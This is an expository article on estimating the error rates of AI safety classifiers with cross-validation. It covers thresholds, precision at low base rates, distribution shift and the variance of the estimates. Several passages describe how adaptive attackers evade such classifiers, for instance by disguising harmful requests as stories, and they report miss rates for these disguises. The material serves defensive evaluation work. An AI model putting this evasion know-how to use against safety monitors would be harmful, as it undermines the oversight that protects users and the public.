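# Cross-Validation and the Reliability of Safety Classifiers under Adversarial Shift

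## What safety classifiers do and what a reliability estimate must predict

A safety classifier is a model that labels a prompt or an AI output as harmful or harmless. AI companies run these classifiers alongside their chatbots because training a chatbot to refuse harmful requests does not stop every determined user. When the classifier flags an exchange, the company can block the reply or send the exchange for further review. Before relying on a classifier, its developers want to know how often it will be wrong. They usually estimate this with k-fold cross-validation, in which they split their labelled data into k parts and, for each part, train a model on the others and test it on that part. This gives an error rate on text they already have, which can differ greatly from the rate they need to predict, the error rate on future text, including text from people trying to get past the classifier.

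### From text to score to decision

Many safety classifiers first turn the text into a score and then turn the score into a decision. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe a case from Google DeepMind. Their classifiers are probes, meaning small classifiers trained on the internal activations of a language model (the numbers it computes as it reads). A user sends a prompt x, Gemini processes it, and the probe turns the resulting activations into a score s(x) between 0 and 1. The probe flags the prompt as a request for help with a cyberattack if

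s(x) > τ

where τ is a threshold that the developers fix in advance.

Lowering the threshold τ catches more harmful text but also flags more harmless text, so someone has to decide how much weight to give each kind of error. Kramár and colleagues picked the threshold that minimised a weighted average of error rates, with a weight of 50 on false alarms in ordinary traffic, 5 on missed attacks and 2 on false alarms for harmless security questions that look like attacks. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) instead set thresholds so that a classifier flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. They also screened all traffic with a classifier that used little compute. In one version, about a tenth of the traffic went on to a more accurate classifier that used more compute, so many false alarms were acceptable at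 the first stage. Their final system flagged 0.05% of Anthropic's real traffic.

Some classifiers return no score. In *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) study general-purpose language models that act as classifiers by following a written instruction to answer "block" or "allow". Because there is no threshold to adjust, developers have to change the wording of the instruction.

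### Four ways to count errors

A hypothetical company has 10,000 labelled chatbot outputs, 500 of them harmful. Of the harmful outputs, 450 are plain and 50 are disguised, for instance as a scene in a story. In cross-validation, its classifier misses 4 of the plain ones and 6 of the disguised ones, and wrongly flags 95 of the 9,500 harmless outputs.

The miss rate is the share of harmful outputs that the classifier lets through, here 10 out of 500, or 2%. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless outputs that it flags, here 95 out of 9,500, or 1%. The 2% miss rate that the company reports is an average over plain and disguised harmful outputs. The classifier misses 0.9% of the plain ones and 12% of the disguised ones, and the average is low because nine in ten of the harmful outputs are plain.

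Developers need both the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, since either can look excellent alone. *MultiTurnPSB* (2026), which tests safety classifiers on medical questions, compares one built on Claude Sonnet with one built on GPT-4.1-mini. The Claude classifier missed 0.86% of harmful prompts and flagged 16% of harmless ones, while the GPT classifier missed 5.4% and flagged 45%. A clinic that looked only at misses might accept either classifier. Accuracy is an even worse guide, because a classifier that never flags anything is right 95% of the time on the invented company's data.

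A third measure, AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Because AUC does not depend on the threshold, it is useful for comparing classifiers before anyone has chosen one. For the same reason, a high AUC does not guarantee low error rates at the threshold a company ends up using.

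Precision is the share of flagged items that really are harmful. Unlike the other three it depends on how common harmful items are. If π is the harmful share of all items, m the miss rate and a the false alarm rate, then by Bayes' rule

precision = π(1 − m) / [π(1 − m) + (1 − π)a]

The company's labelled data are 5% harmful, and its precision there is a comfortable 84%. Now keep the classifier exactly as it is and let harmful outputs become rarer:

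| Harmful share | Harmful per million outputs | Caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,000 | 49,000 | 9,500 | 84% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 9,800 | 9,900 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 980 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 98 | 9,999 | 1% |

The number of false alarms barely changes because nearly all outputs are harmless in every row, while the number of harmful outputs for the classifier to catch keeps falling.

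Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, measured this on detectors that look for AI agents taken over by planted instructions. One detector had an AUC of 0.879, but with attacks in 2% of sessions its precision was 7.6%, or about twelve false alerts for every true one. With attacks in 0.1% of sessions, their formula gives a precision of 0.4%. Precision also depended on the kind of harmless session. At the 2% attack rate, it was 11.7% when all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% when they all resembled attacks. Abbasi and colleagues also audited eleven published evaluations of such detectors and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test sets. Precision measured on such a test set is nearly meaningless for a company whose real rate is one in a thousand.

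Some recent work corrects for this. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) applies the formula to language models that look for hidden intentions in other models' outputs, and finds that precision collapses by the time the share falls to 5%. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that try to predict unethical behaviour by a language model, reports precision at an assumed rate of 8%. It takes that rate from data on malicious user queries, which it acknowledges is a proxy.

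Nobody knows the true share very well, because counting harmful items in millions of conversations takes a detector, and detectors disagree. *ShareChat* (2025), a dataset of real chatbot conversations, puts toxic conversations at roughly 3% to 4% on Perplexity and 11% to 13% on Grok. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) found that at least one detector flagged 4.96% of user turns. But of the turns that a word list flagged, a moderation model labeled only about a tenth as harassment. An audit put the precision of the word list's hate category at 1.3%. These figures mostly cover rudeness and sexual content, and serious requests for help with weapons are presumably much rarer.

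A classifier with low precision can still be useful, depending on what a flag triggers. A hundred false alarms per real case may matter little if a flag only sends the text to a second classifier, but they do matter if it sends the text to a human reviewer or refuses a paying customer.

### The assumption behind the estimate

Cross-validation rests on the i.i.d. assumption, the assumption that all data, past and future, are independent draws from one distribution. "Identical" means that the distribution stays the same, and "independent" means that no input depends on another. Call the distribution of the labelled data P. The miss rate that cross-validation tries to estimate is then

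R(P) = the probability that the classifier lets x through, when x is a random harmful item from P

Jawad and colleagues define their missed-attack rate this way and state the assumption explicitly. Their method chooses an instruction whose missed-attack rate stays, with high probability, below a limit the user sets, provided that the examples used for checking are drawn independently from the distribution of attacks. They prove this guarantee, but it does not apply if next month's attacks come from a different distribution.

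Q is the distribution of inputs that the classifier receives in use, and R(Q) is its miss rate on that distribution. Distribution shift is any difference between P and Q. *Shift Happens* (2021) defines it as any change in the joint distribution of inputs and labels. Because this definition is so broad, statisticians group shifts by what stays fixed.

Sometimes only the proportion of harmful text changes, while harmful and harmless text each look the same as before. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) calls this prior probability shift, or label shift. The table above shows an example in which precision falls while the miss rate and the false alarm rate stay the same.

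In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the correct label for any given text stays the same. Suppose disguised outputs grow from 10% to 50% of harmful outputs. Even if the classifier hasn't changed and still misses 0.9% of plain harmful outputs and 12% of disguised ones, its overall miss rate rises from about 2% to about 6.4%.

The meaning of the labels can also change. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) lists this under concept shift, where the correct labels change even though the texts may stay the same. Suppose the company rewrites its policy so that 100 outputs that used to count as harmless now count as harmful, and the classifier lets all 100 through. It now misses 110 of 600 harmful outputs, or 18%. *Shift Happens* points out that concept shift is generally hard to adapt to because the relationship between text and label has changed in some unknown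 way. For a safety classifier, the practical solution is usually to relabel the old data.

*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) warns that label shift and covariate shift can overlap, as they can at the invented company. If the share of harmful texts doubles there and nothing else changes, the change is label shift because the texts within each class are distributed as before, and it is also covariate shift because each text keeps its label. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* argues that, in its setting, data alone cannot distinguish the two. Correcting an estimate for shift therefore requires an assumption about what stayed fixed.

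Kramár and colleagues show how large the effect can be on a real classifier. Their simplest probe, which averages its evidence over the whole prompt, missed 14% of short attack prompts and 99% of attacks placed in very long stretches of code, presumably because averaging dilutes the signal from the few harmful lines. The probe they finally selected, which reads the prompt in small windows, missed only 3% of the long prompts. Yet it missed 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as narratives, compared with 9% of short attacks, so handling long prompts did not make it robust to narrative rewriting.

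### Why an attacker is different from drift

Ordinary drift does not depend on which classifier the company runs. Users who start writing stories in the autumn, for example, do not check which ones get through. An adaptive attacker chooses inputs in response to the classifier in use, testing which ones get through and keeping those that do. For a classifier f, A(f) denotes the distribution of inputs that such an attacker sends, and R(A) denotes the miss rate on them.

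Because A(f) depends on f, no dataset collected before f exists can be a sample from A(f). Improving f also changes A(f). If the company retrains on disguised stories until f catches them all, attackers stop sending them. A low miss rate on last year's attacks may therefore only mean that those attacks are out of date.

Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2017) raised this objection to k-fold cross-validation specifically in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, with spam filters and intrusion detectors in mind. They argue that cross-validation resamples the design data and so assumes that future data will follow the same distribution, while an intelligent adversary makes the future distribution hard to predict. They also distinguish tests for drift, which check whether the classifier recovers quickly after a change, from tests for attacks, which look for the worst weaknesses before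 deployment. Their model splits the data into class proportions and the distribution of inputs within each class, and lets the attacker alter only some of these pieces. In the running example, an attacker controls some harmful text and none of the harmless text, so the false alarm rate can stay at a healthy-looking 1% while the miss rate climbs.

How high R(A) goes depends on what the attacker can do. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) notes that attackers break both halves of the i.i.d. assumption, because they can send unusual inputs and can repeat one that succeeds. The usual measure of robustness averages the loss over randomly drawn ordinary inputs, each modified by the attacker within set limits to do the most damage. Goodfellow (2019) objects in *A Research Agenda* that this is not a true worst case, because a real attacker may also choose the starting input. The extreme worst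 case is useless as a measure, since a fixed classifier that makes any mistake has a miss rate of 100% against an attacker who finds the mistake and repeats it.

So R(A) is useful only once the attacker is specified. Biggio and colleagues ask for the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. The goal matters because disguising a request can make the model's answers less accurate. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two disguising techniques on Claude Opus 4, its accuracy on a set of hard science questions fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. An attacker who needs correct answers therefore cannot use every disguise that gets past the classifier.

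### The gap as a sum

Let R̂ be the reported miss rate, 2% in the example. The company cares about R(A), and the gap between them splits exactly into three parts:

R(A) − R̂ = [R(P) − R̂] + [R(Q) − R(P)] + [R(A) − R(Q)]

R(P) and R(Q) cancel because each is added once and subtracted once. R(P) − R̂ is sampling and selection error. Six misses among fifty disguised outputs could have been three or nine by luck, and if the company tried many settings and kept the one with the lowest miss rate, part of that low rate is luck too. R(Q) − R(P) is the change in error from moving from the labelled data to the inputs met in use. R(A) − R(Q) is the error an attacker adds by adapting.

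Suppose the cross-validated rates are exactly right, half of the harmful outputs in use are disguised, and an attacker then finds a disguise that passes the classifier 40% of the time. Sampling and selection error is zero, but the move to Q adds 4.4 percentage points to the miss rate, and the attacker adds another 33.6. A larger labelled sample of the same kind would not have revealed any of this 38-point increase.

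The sum has a precedent in image recognition. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the test sets of two benchmarks, following the original procedures as closely as they could, and saw accuracy drop by 3% to 15% on one and 11% to 14% on the other. They split the drop into an adaptivity gap (from tuning models on the old test set), a distribution gap and ordinary sampling error. Sampling error was too small to explain the drop. Tuning was probably not the cause either, since the ranking of the models barely changed and the later, more heavily tuned ones lost less accuracy. That left the distribution gap, even though nobody was attacking the models and the researchers were trying to keep the distribution the same.

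The sum is an identity, so it holds whatever the numbers are. Any of the bracketed terms can be negative, for example when real traffic is easier than the labelled data. The line between shift and adaptation depends on the choice of Q. A company that already expects every harmful output to be disguised would attribute 10 points to shift and 28 to the attacker. The split helps identify which terms a given method can measure. Labelled data can help measure sampling and selection error, but measuring shift requires some knowledge of deployment, and measuring adaptation requires someone who actually attacks the classifier.

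The next sections cover these terms in order. They start with cross-validation and the search over settings, followed by splits, model choice and reweighting for the move to Q, and then tests with inputs written to fool the classifier. Bounds on rare failures and monitoring after deployment come later because they apply to the whole sum.

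## How k-fold cross-validation estimates error and its uncertainty

Suppose the invented company got its 2% miss rate from ten-fold cross-validation and fixed every setting beforehand, so it was not choosing among models. The 2% can still differ from R(P), the true miss rate on data like the company's own. Part of the difference is a small bias, because each model trains on only 90% of the data. The rest is chance, which is hard to measure because the ten models share most of their training data.

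### The procedure

With n labelled items and k folds, the steps are:

1. Shuffle the items and split them into k folds of m = n/k items each. The company has ten folds of 1,000 outputs.
2. Set one fold aside and train a model on the other k − 1 folds.
3. Run that model on every item in the fold set aside. Record an error eᵢ = 1 if it labels item i wrongly and eᵢ = 0 if it labels it correctly.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each of the other folds.
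5. Average the n recorded errors.

The estimated error rate is therefore

Êrr = (1/n) Σ eᵢ

which is (10 + 95)/10,000, or 1.05%, at the company. For the miss rate, the average runs over the 500 harmful outputs only, which gives the 2%. Each output gets exactly one test, from a model that did not train on it (though it may have trained on a near-duplicate).

The company then trains an eleventh model on all 10,000 outputs and deploys it. No labelled outputs are left to test this model, so the company estimates its error from the errors of the other ten.

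A purely random shuffle can cause problems when harmful outputs are scarce. With 500 harmful outputs, each fold gets about 50, usually between 37 and 63, and this variation matters little. With only 20, a given fold has about a 12% chance of getting none, which leaves its miss rate undefined. Stratified folds avoid this. The company shuffles the harmful and harmless outputs separately and divides each group evenly among the folds, so every fold has the same mix. It can also divide the 50 disguised outputs separately, five to a fold. This keeps any of the ten models from training on unusually few disguised examples, but there are still only 50 to test on.

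Because AUC compares pairs of items, the company also has to choose between computing it inside each fold and averaging the ten results, or pooling all 10,000 scores and computing a single AUC. Pooling compares scores from different models, which may not use the same scale. For example, two folds might each contain one harmful and one harmless output. Model A scores the harmful output in its fold 0.9 and the harmless one 0.7, while model B scores those in its fold 0.6 and 0.4. Both models rank their own pair correctly, so the averaged AUC is 1. In the pooled data, B's harmful output scores below A's harmless one, so one of the four harmful-harmless pairs is ranked incorrectly and the AUC is 0.75.

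The averaged figure fits the definition of AUC better, since a deployed classifier is a single model. But it hides a problem with using a fixed threshold. At τ = 0.65, model A wrongly flags its harmless output and model B misses its harmful one, although each has a perfect AUC. A large gap between the two figures is therefore a warning that one threshold may not suit every retrained version of the classifier.

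### The bias from training on less data

Each of the ten models learns from 9,000 outputs, while the deployed model learns from 10,000. If more data help, the ten models are slightly worse, so the error estimate is slightly too high.

*Cross-validation* (Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2022) corrects for this by assuming that error falls with the amount of training data n as a + b/n. Under that assumption, k-fold cross-validation overestimates the error by b/((k − 1)n). Suppose the company's miss rate follows this curve, approaching 1% as training data grows and equalling 2% at 9,000 training outputs. Ten-fold cross-validation, which trains each model on 9,000 of the 10,000 outputs, would give 2.0%, while the deployed model, trained on all 10,000, has a true rate of 1.9%. Two-fold cross-validation, which trains on only 5,000, would give 2.8%.

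The bias can be larger when data are scarce. In one simulation by Bates and colleagues, with 100 observations and 20 features, the true error averaged 28.7% and the cross-validation estimate averaged 30.4%. They explain that the bias is negligible compared with the random error if the number of features stays fixed as the data grow. It may not be if the number of features grows too, especially for methods that try to select a few useful features from many. Using more folds reduces the bias. For a safety classifier, the bias is at least in the cautious direction, since it makes the miss rate look higher than it is.

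### Which error the estimate is about

A company wants to know the error of the model it is about to deploy. Bates and colleagues argue that cross-validation mostly estimates something else, the average error of all the models that the same training method would produce from different datasets of the same size. In their notation the two quantities are

Err_XY = the expected error on a new item of the model trained on the data in hand

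Err = the average of Err_XY over all possible training sets

They prove this for ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a straight-line relationship, with squared error as the loss. They also assume that the true relationship is linear and the noise is Gaussian with constant variance. Then the fitted model's true error depends on the data only through the model's coefficients, while the cross-validation estimate depends only on the residuals, the differences between the observed and fitted values. Coefficients and residuals are independent once the features are fixed, which is a classical result. So the estimate gives no information about whether this particular model is better or worse than usual for those features. Cross-validating on fresh outcomes drawn for the same features would give an equally good estimate of the original model's error.

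If the number of features grows in proportion to the number of observations, the correlation between the cross-validation estimate and Err_XY goes to zero. The same holds for estimates from a single training-test split followed by refitting on all the data, and for estimates from the bootstrap, which resamples the data with replacement.

This result is strong but covers a narrow case. For logistic regression, Bates and colleagues have only simulations, in which the estimate was slightly more precise for Err than for Err_XY and had a small positive correlation with Err_XY. With regularization (a penalty that keeps coefficients small), the estimate also tracked Err_XY weakly. When the number of features is fixed and the data keep growing, the difference between Err and Err_XY becomes too small to matter. These findings don't settle whether cross-validation better estimates Err or Err_XY for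 a fine-tuned language model, or even for a probe.

How well the 2% average describes the eleventh model depends on how much the miss rate would vary if the company retrained on fresh data of the same kind. If it would stay between 1.9% and 2.1%, the average is good enough for the company. If it could be anywhere from 1% to 4%, the average still describes the training method fairly, but it is a poor estimate of the eleventh model's miss rate.

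### The usual confidence interval

The simplest interval treats the recorded errors as independent. For the miss rate the standard error is

SE = √(R̂(1 − R̂)/500) = √(0.02 × 0.98/500) ≈ 0.63 percentage points

and the 95% interval is 2% ± 1.96 × 0.63, or roughly 0.8% to 3.2%. The normal approximation behind it is rough with only ten misses, and with no misses at all it would give an interval of zero width. Bates and colleagues transform error rates before computing their intervals, to stabilise the variance. With the standard transformation for proportions, the arcsine of the square root, the company's interval becomes about 1.0% to 3.4%.

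The same formula gives a wider interval for the disguised outputs alone, 3% to 21%, because there are only 50 of them. If disguised requests are the company's main worry, the overall interval greatly understates the company's uncertainty.

Even for the average over plain and disguised outputs, the interval accounts for only part of the sampling uncertainty. A different sample of 10,000 outputs would have changed both the harmful outputs used for testing and the trained models, but the interval reflects only the change in testing.

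In one simulation, Bates and colleagues generated 90 observations with 1,000 features, only four of which mattered, and fitted a logistic regression with a penalty that sets most coefficients to zero. Intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. They would have had to be about 1.6 times as wide to miss it only 10% of the time. If the same factor applied to the company's interval, it would run from about 0% to 4%.

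There is no particular reason to think the company's factor is 1.6. Bates and colleagues expect the usual interval to do better with more observations per feature and more regularization. In their simulations with 20 features and ordinary least squares, the usual interval was poor until there were about 400 observations. The company has 10,000 outputs, but a probe may use thousands of activations as features and learn about harm from only 500 examples.

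### Why the errors are correlated

The same model classifies every output in a fold. If that model is unusually bad, it is more likely to misclassify each of them, so their errors are correlated. Different models classify outputs in different folds, but with ten folds, any two of those models share 8,000 of their 9,000 training outputs. For any two outputs in different folds, each also helps train the model that classifies the other.

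Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, show that three numbers describe all of this. Write σ² for the variance of a single error, ω for the covariance of two errors in the same fold, and γ for the covariance of two errors in different folds. The variance of the cross-validation estimate is then

Var(Êrr) = (1/n)σ² + ((m − 1)/n)ω + ((n − m)/n)γ

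The usual interval keeps the σ² term and sets ω and γ to zero. Even tiny covariances matter because there are so many pairs. For the company's 500 harmful outputs, with 50 in each fold, the weights are 1/500 on σ², 49/500 on ω and 450/500 on γ. A between-fold covariance γ of 1/450 of σ² would therefore double the variance given by the σ² term alone.

It would be natural to estimate ω and γ from the recorded errors and put them into the formula. Bengio and Grandvalet prove that this cannot work in general: no estimator built from the errors of one cross-validation run is unbiased for the variance under every distribution. The proof in the shorter conference version by Bengio and Grandvalet is brief. They first show that an unbiased estimator would have to be a weighted sum of products of two errors. If μ is the average error, the expected value of any such sum has the form

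a(σ² + μ²) + b(ω + μ²) + c(γ + μ²)

To match the variance for every distribution, the weights must be a = 1/n, b = (m − 1)/n and c = (n − m)/n, which add up to one. But the weights must add up to zero for μ² to drop out, so no choice of weights meets both conditions.

One run of k-fold cross-validation produces a single value of Êrr, which is not enough to estimate how much Êrr would vary from one dataset to another. Reshuffling the same data into new folds does not help, because the new runs are not independent of the first.

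The usual interval can still be close to correct despite the theorem. Bengio and Grandvalet simulated linear regression with 30 features and ten folds, and found that the between-fold covariance contributed heavily to the variance in small samples and much less in large ones. When they added outliers, though, the covariance contributed about as much as σ² even with 20 observations per parameter. Harmful data with a few very odd examples may be closer to the simulation with outliers.

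### A corrected interval

Bates and colleagues get around the theorem by doing more than one run. They set one fold aside and cross-validate on the remaining data, which gives an estimated error. Then they train a model on all the remaining data and measure its error rate on the fold set aside. The gap between the two numbers reflects how wrong the estimate was, plus the noise from testing on a small fold. For the held-out test this noise is easy to measure, because the errors of a fixed model on fresh items are independent. Subtracting it leaves the quantity they want:

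E[(estimate − true error)²] = E[(estimate − held-out error)²] − E[(held-out error − true error)²]

The procedure is repeated for every fold and for 200 random divisions of the data, and the interval is built from the average of the results. This average is provably unbiased for cross-validation on a slightly smaller sample, with one fold fewer, so it is rescaled to the full sample.

Bates and colleagues call their procedure nested cross-validation. That name more often means an outer loop that estimates error around an inner loop that chooses hyper-parameters (settings fixed before or outside training, such as the strength of a penalty). Their inner loop doesn't choose anything, so "corrected interval" is a less confusing name for the interval they produce.

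The table gives the share of intervals that missed the true error of the model in hand. It should be 10% throughout.

| Data | Usual interval | Corrected interval |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 100 observations, 20 features, best possible error 22.5% | 14% | 5% |
| Simulated, 90 observations, 1,000 uncorrelated features | 28% | 13% |
| Simulated, 200 observations, 1,000 uncorrelated features | 21% | 8% |
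| Radar images of crops, 50 observations, 174 features | 14% | 8% |
| Crime rates of US communities, 50 observations, 99 features | 24% | 14% |

The corrected interval's miss rate was closer to 10% in most of these cases, but the interval was still too narrow in two of them and too wide in the first. The correction also needs about 1,000 times as many model fits as ordinary cross-validation. That took about ten seconds for a small logistic regression, so it is probably practical for a company to use on a simple probe, but it is not feasible for a fine-tuned language model.

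A solution that takes less computation is to skip the eleventh model. The company can train on 80% of its data, test on the other 20% and deploy the model it tested. The test errors are then independent given that model, so the standard interval is valid for it, provided there are enough misses for the normal approximation. However, with only 100 harmful outputs in the test data, the interval is about 2.2 times as wide, and the deployed model is trained on fewer examples.

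### Where the variance comes from

O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, approach the problem by following a single item through the procedure. It plays two roles. In validation it contributes its own error, and in training it changes the models that test other items. They give each item i a validation weight vᵢ, its share of all the tests, and a training weight wᵢ, its share of all the training. Each set of weights adds up to one. For a measure that averages over all items, the variance is

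Var(Êrr) = σ_V² Σvᵢ² + σ_T² Σwᵢ² + 2σ_VT Σvᵢwᵢ + higher-order terms

Here σ_V² is the variance across items of the expected error on an item when it is in validation. σ_T² is the variance across items of an item's effect on the model's expected error when the item is in training, scaled by the size of the training set. σ_VT is the covariance between these two quantities. The higher-order terms come from interactions between items, for example when a model learns something from two rare examples together that it would not learn from either alone.

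In k-fold cross-validation every item is in validation once and in training k − 1 times. All the weights therefore equal 1/n, whatever the shuffle, and O'Connell and Speiser call such a design balanced. The formula reduces to

Var(Êrr) ≈ (σ_V² + σ_T² + 2σ_VT)/n

Unequal weights can only increase this variance. Suppose the company instead drew ten random test sets of 1,000 outputs, each from the full 10,000. About 35% of the outputs would never be in a test set and others would be in several, so the σ_V² part of the variance would be 1.9 times as large.

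The reduced formula does not depend on the number of folds, k, contrary to the common belief that more folds increase variance because the training sets overlap more. The overlap makes errors covary, but the covariances add up to the same total, (σ_T² + 2σ_VT)/n, for any k. O'Connell and Speiser also argue that leave-one-out cross-validation, where k = n, usually has the lowest variance of any choice of k, though they acknowledge that this can reverse for some learning methods. The company would need 10,000 training runs to use leave-one-out.

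The usual confidence interval is based on an estimate of σ_V²/n and omits the other variance terms. Bates and colleagues found it too narrow in most of their experiments, but in principle it can also be too wide, because σ_VT can be negative. The omitted terms vanish at first order if training minimises the same smooth loss that the developers report. A miss rate doesn't meet this condition, since training usually minimises a smooth measure of how far scores are from the labels. In a simulation by O'Connell and Speiser where the reported loss was squared error on predicted probabilities, the omitted terms made up 45% of the first-order variance.

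Their formula also explains why the spread of results across repeated shuffles measures only how much the result depends on the shuffle. The spread leaves out the variation from drawing a different sample of outputs, which is usually much larger. A company that repeats ten-fold cross-validation on the same 10,000 outputs with twenty different shuffles, and finds miss rates between 1.8% and 2.2%, would be making a common mistake if it took that range as its margin of error.

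AUC behaves differently because it is computed from pairs of one harmful and one harmless output. The company has 500 × 9,500, or 4.75 million, such pairs, but ten-fold cross-validation with averaged AUC compares only the 475,000 that share a fold. The shuffle determines which pairs these are, and this adds noise. The extra noise grows with the number of folds, and for a given sample size it is about five times as large with 5% harmful items as with equal classes. It is a second-order effect, but it means that more folds are not always better. In the simulations, five folds gave a less variable AUC than ten at every sample size tried. O'Connell and Speiser recommend splitting the harmful and harmless items separately into k folds each, then training one model for each combination of one held-out harmful fold and one held-out harmless fold. This compares every pair exactly once, but with ten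 folds it requires training 100 models instead of ten.

The full variance identity, including its higher-order terms, is exact at any sample size. It requires i.i.d. data, errors with finite variance, a training method that does not depend on the order of the items, and splits chosen without looking at the data (or, for AUC, at anything except the labels). The random seed must be fixed or averaged over, so the result excludes variation between seeds. Dropping the higher-order terms also requires that the separate effects of individual items account for most of the variance. For the number of folds not to matter, the influence of an item must also converge to the same limit for every k as the training set grows. This fails, for example, if developers set a penalty according to the size of the full dataset and apply it unchanged to smaller training sets.

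O'Connell and Speiser tested their predictions on a simple smoothing method with two features and between 250 and 1,000 observations. The measured variances were 0.992 to 1.060 times the predicted ones. This is good evidence that the algebra is correct, but we don't yet know whether the first-order formula is accurate for a large neural network. The miss rate is also a slightly awkward case, because harmless outputs affect it only through training.

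They also offer no ready-made interval, but they suggest simulating new datasets from an estimated population and rerunning the whole procedure on each. The results are only as good as the estimated population. For safety classifiers, this would mean generating realistic harmful outputs, including ones unlike those the company has collected.

### What more data would not fix

Bates and colleagues, Bengio and Grandvalet, and O'Connell and Speiser all assume i.i.d. data. Suppose the company labels a hundred times as many outputs from the same source, and the classifier misses 1,000 of 50,000 harmful ones. The usual interval for the miss rate shrinks to between 1.9% and 2.1%, and with that much data the corrections above may hardly change it. But the whole interval is still far below the 6.4% miss rate when half of the harmful outputs are disguised.

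## How automated hyper-parameter search makes the estimate optimistic

So far the invented company has fixed every setting before cross-validating. Developers usually let a program try many settings instead, keep the one with the lowest cross-validated error, and report that error. The error is lowest partly because the setting is good and partly because of luck on the validation data, the data used to choose between models. The reported error is therefore too low on average.

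### The search loop

A hyper-parameter search repeats these steps:

1. Pick a setting λ, which is one value for every hyper-parameter.
2. Cross-validate a classifier with that setting and record its error, val(λ).
3. If val(λ) is the lowest error so far, make λ the new incumbent, meaning the current best.
4. Go back to step 1, or stop and return the incumbent if the budget has run out.

Search methods differ mainly in step 1. Grid search lists a few values for each hyper-parameter and tries every combination, so five penalty strengths, four network layers and five random seeds make 100 settings. Random search draws each setting at random from ranges that the developers specify. Bayesian optimization fits a statistical model to the scores so far, estimates how well untried settings would do and how uncertain each estimate is, and tries the most promising one. It often needs fewer tries, but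 noise in the earlier scores affects which settings it tries next.

For a probe, the hyper-parameters include the layer of the language model that it reads, the strength of the penalty and the random seed. A search can also cover the probe's design, as the search for the Gemini probes did. For a language model that follows a written instruction, developers search over wordings of that instruction. When to stop training is also a hyper-parameter. *GeNeX* (2026), which combines neural networks into ensembles, treats every saved checkpoint as a query to the validation data, so 100 settings with ten checkpoints each make 1,000 queries.

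The decision threshold τ is also a hyper-parameter. Developers cannot choose it by miss rate alone, because a classifier that flags everything misses nothing. They might pick the highest threshold that misses only 10 of the 500 harmful outputs, which puts it just below the eleventh-lowest score. If the classifier is otherwise fixed, a new harmful output is equally likely to take any of 501 places in the ranking, and the classifier misses it if it takes one of the lowest 11. The expected miss rate is 11/501, or 2.2%, but the company would report 2%. This bias is small because changing the threshold does not change the scores. Searching over whole models can bias the estimate much more.

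### Why the winner's score is too low

Suppose the company tries 100 settings that all have a true miss rate of 2%, and scores each on its own independent sample of 500 harmful outputs. Each setting misses 10 outputs on average, with a standard deviation of about 3. A given setting has a 1% chance of missing three or fewer, but there is a 63% chance that at least one of the 100 will. The lowest count is 3.2 on average, so the company would report a miss rate of about 0.6% for a classifier whose true rate is 2%. The usual 95% interval around three misses runs from 0% to 1.3%, which excludes the true rate.

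| Settings tried | Expected best miss rate | True miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2% |
| 10 | 1.1% | 2% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 2% |

More data would make the estimate less optimistic. With 50,000 harmful outputs per setting, the noise would be a tenth as large and the best of 100 settings would score about 1.8%.

Real settings differ in quality, so some of the winner's lead is usually genuine. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the rest. When developers score K candidates on fresh data, the winner's measured gain exceeds its true gain by an average of

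(1 − h²) σ κ

where σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores across candidates, κ is the expected maximum of K standard normal draws (about 2.5 for K = 100), and h² is the share of the variance in measured scores that comes from true differences. If h² is one half, half of the winner's lead over the average candidate is real. In the example above h² is zero and the whole lead is luck. The formula then gives 1.6 percentage points, slightly more than the exact 1.4, because small counts of misses do not follow a normal distribution closely.

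Searches that accept one change at a time have the same problem. Suppose a new wording of an instruction truly makes the classifier worse by e, and the measurement noise has standard deviation e. The wording has a 16% chance of looking like an improvement. When it does, *The Winner's Curse* puts the average measurement error at about 1.53e, so the harmful change looks like a gain of about half e.

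*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) compares the gains from two automatic prompt optimizers with the gain expected from luck alone. In one run, the only edit the optimizer accepted raised the validation score by 0.8 points and lowered the test score by 6.2. In another, the validation score rose by 6.0 points, more than expected from luck alone, and the test score rose by 4.4. Any company has the resources to make this comparison, though the paper presents it as a rough diagnostic, not a rule for accepting changes.

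### Shared validation data shrink the bias

The example with 100 independent samples is a worst case, and it would take 50,000 harmful outputs. In practice the company would score all 100 settings on the same 500 outputs. An easy sample would give every setting a low miss rate, so only luck that differs between settings can help one beat another.

If the scores are roughly normal and every pair has correlation ρ, the selection bias is √(1 − ρ) times what it would be for independent scores. A correlation of 0.75 halves the bias, so the best of the company's 100 settings would score around 1.3% instead of 0.6%. If all the settings made the same mistakes, selection would add no bias. The chance error that the scores share remains in the estimate as ordinary sampling error.

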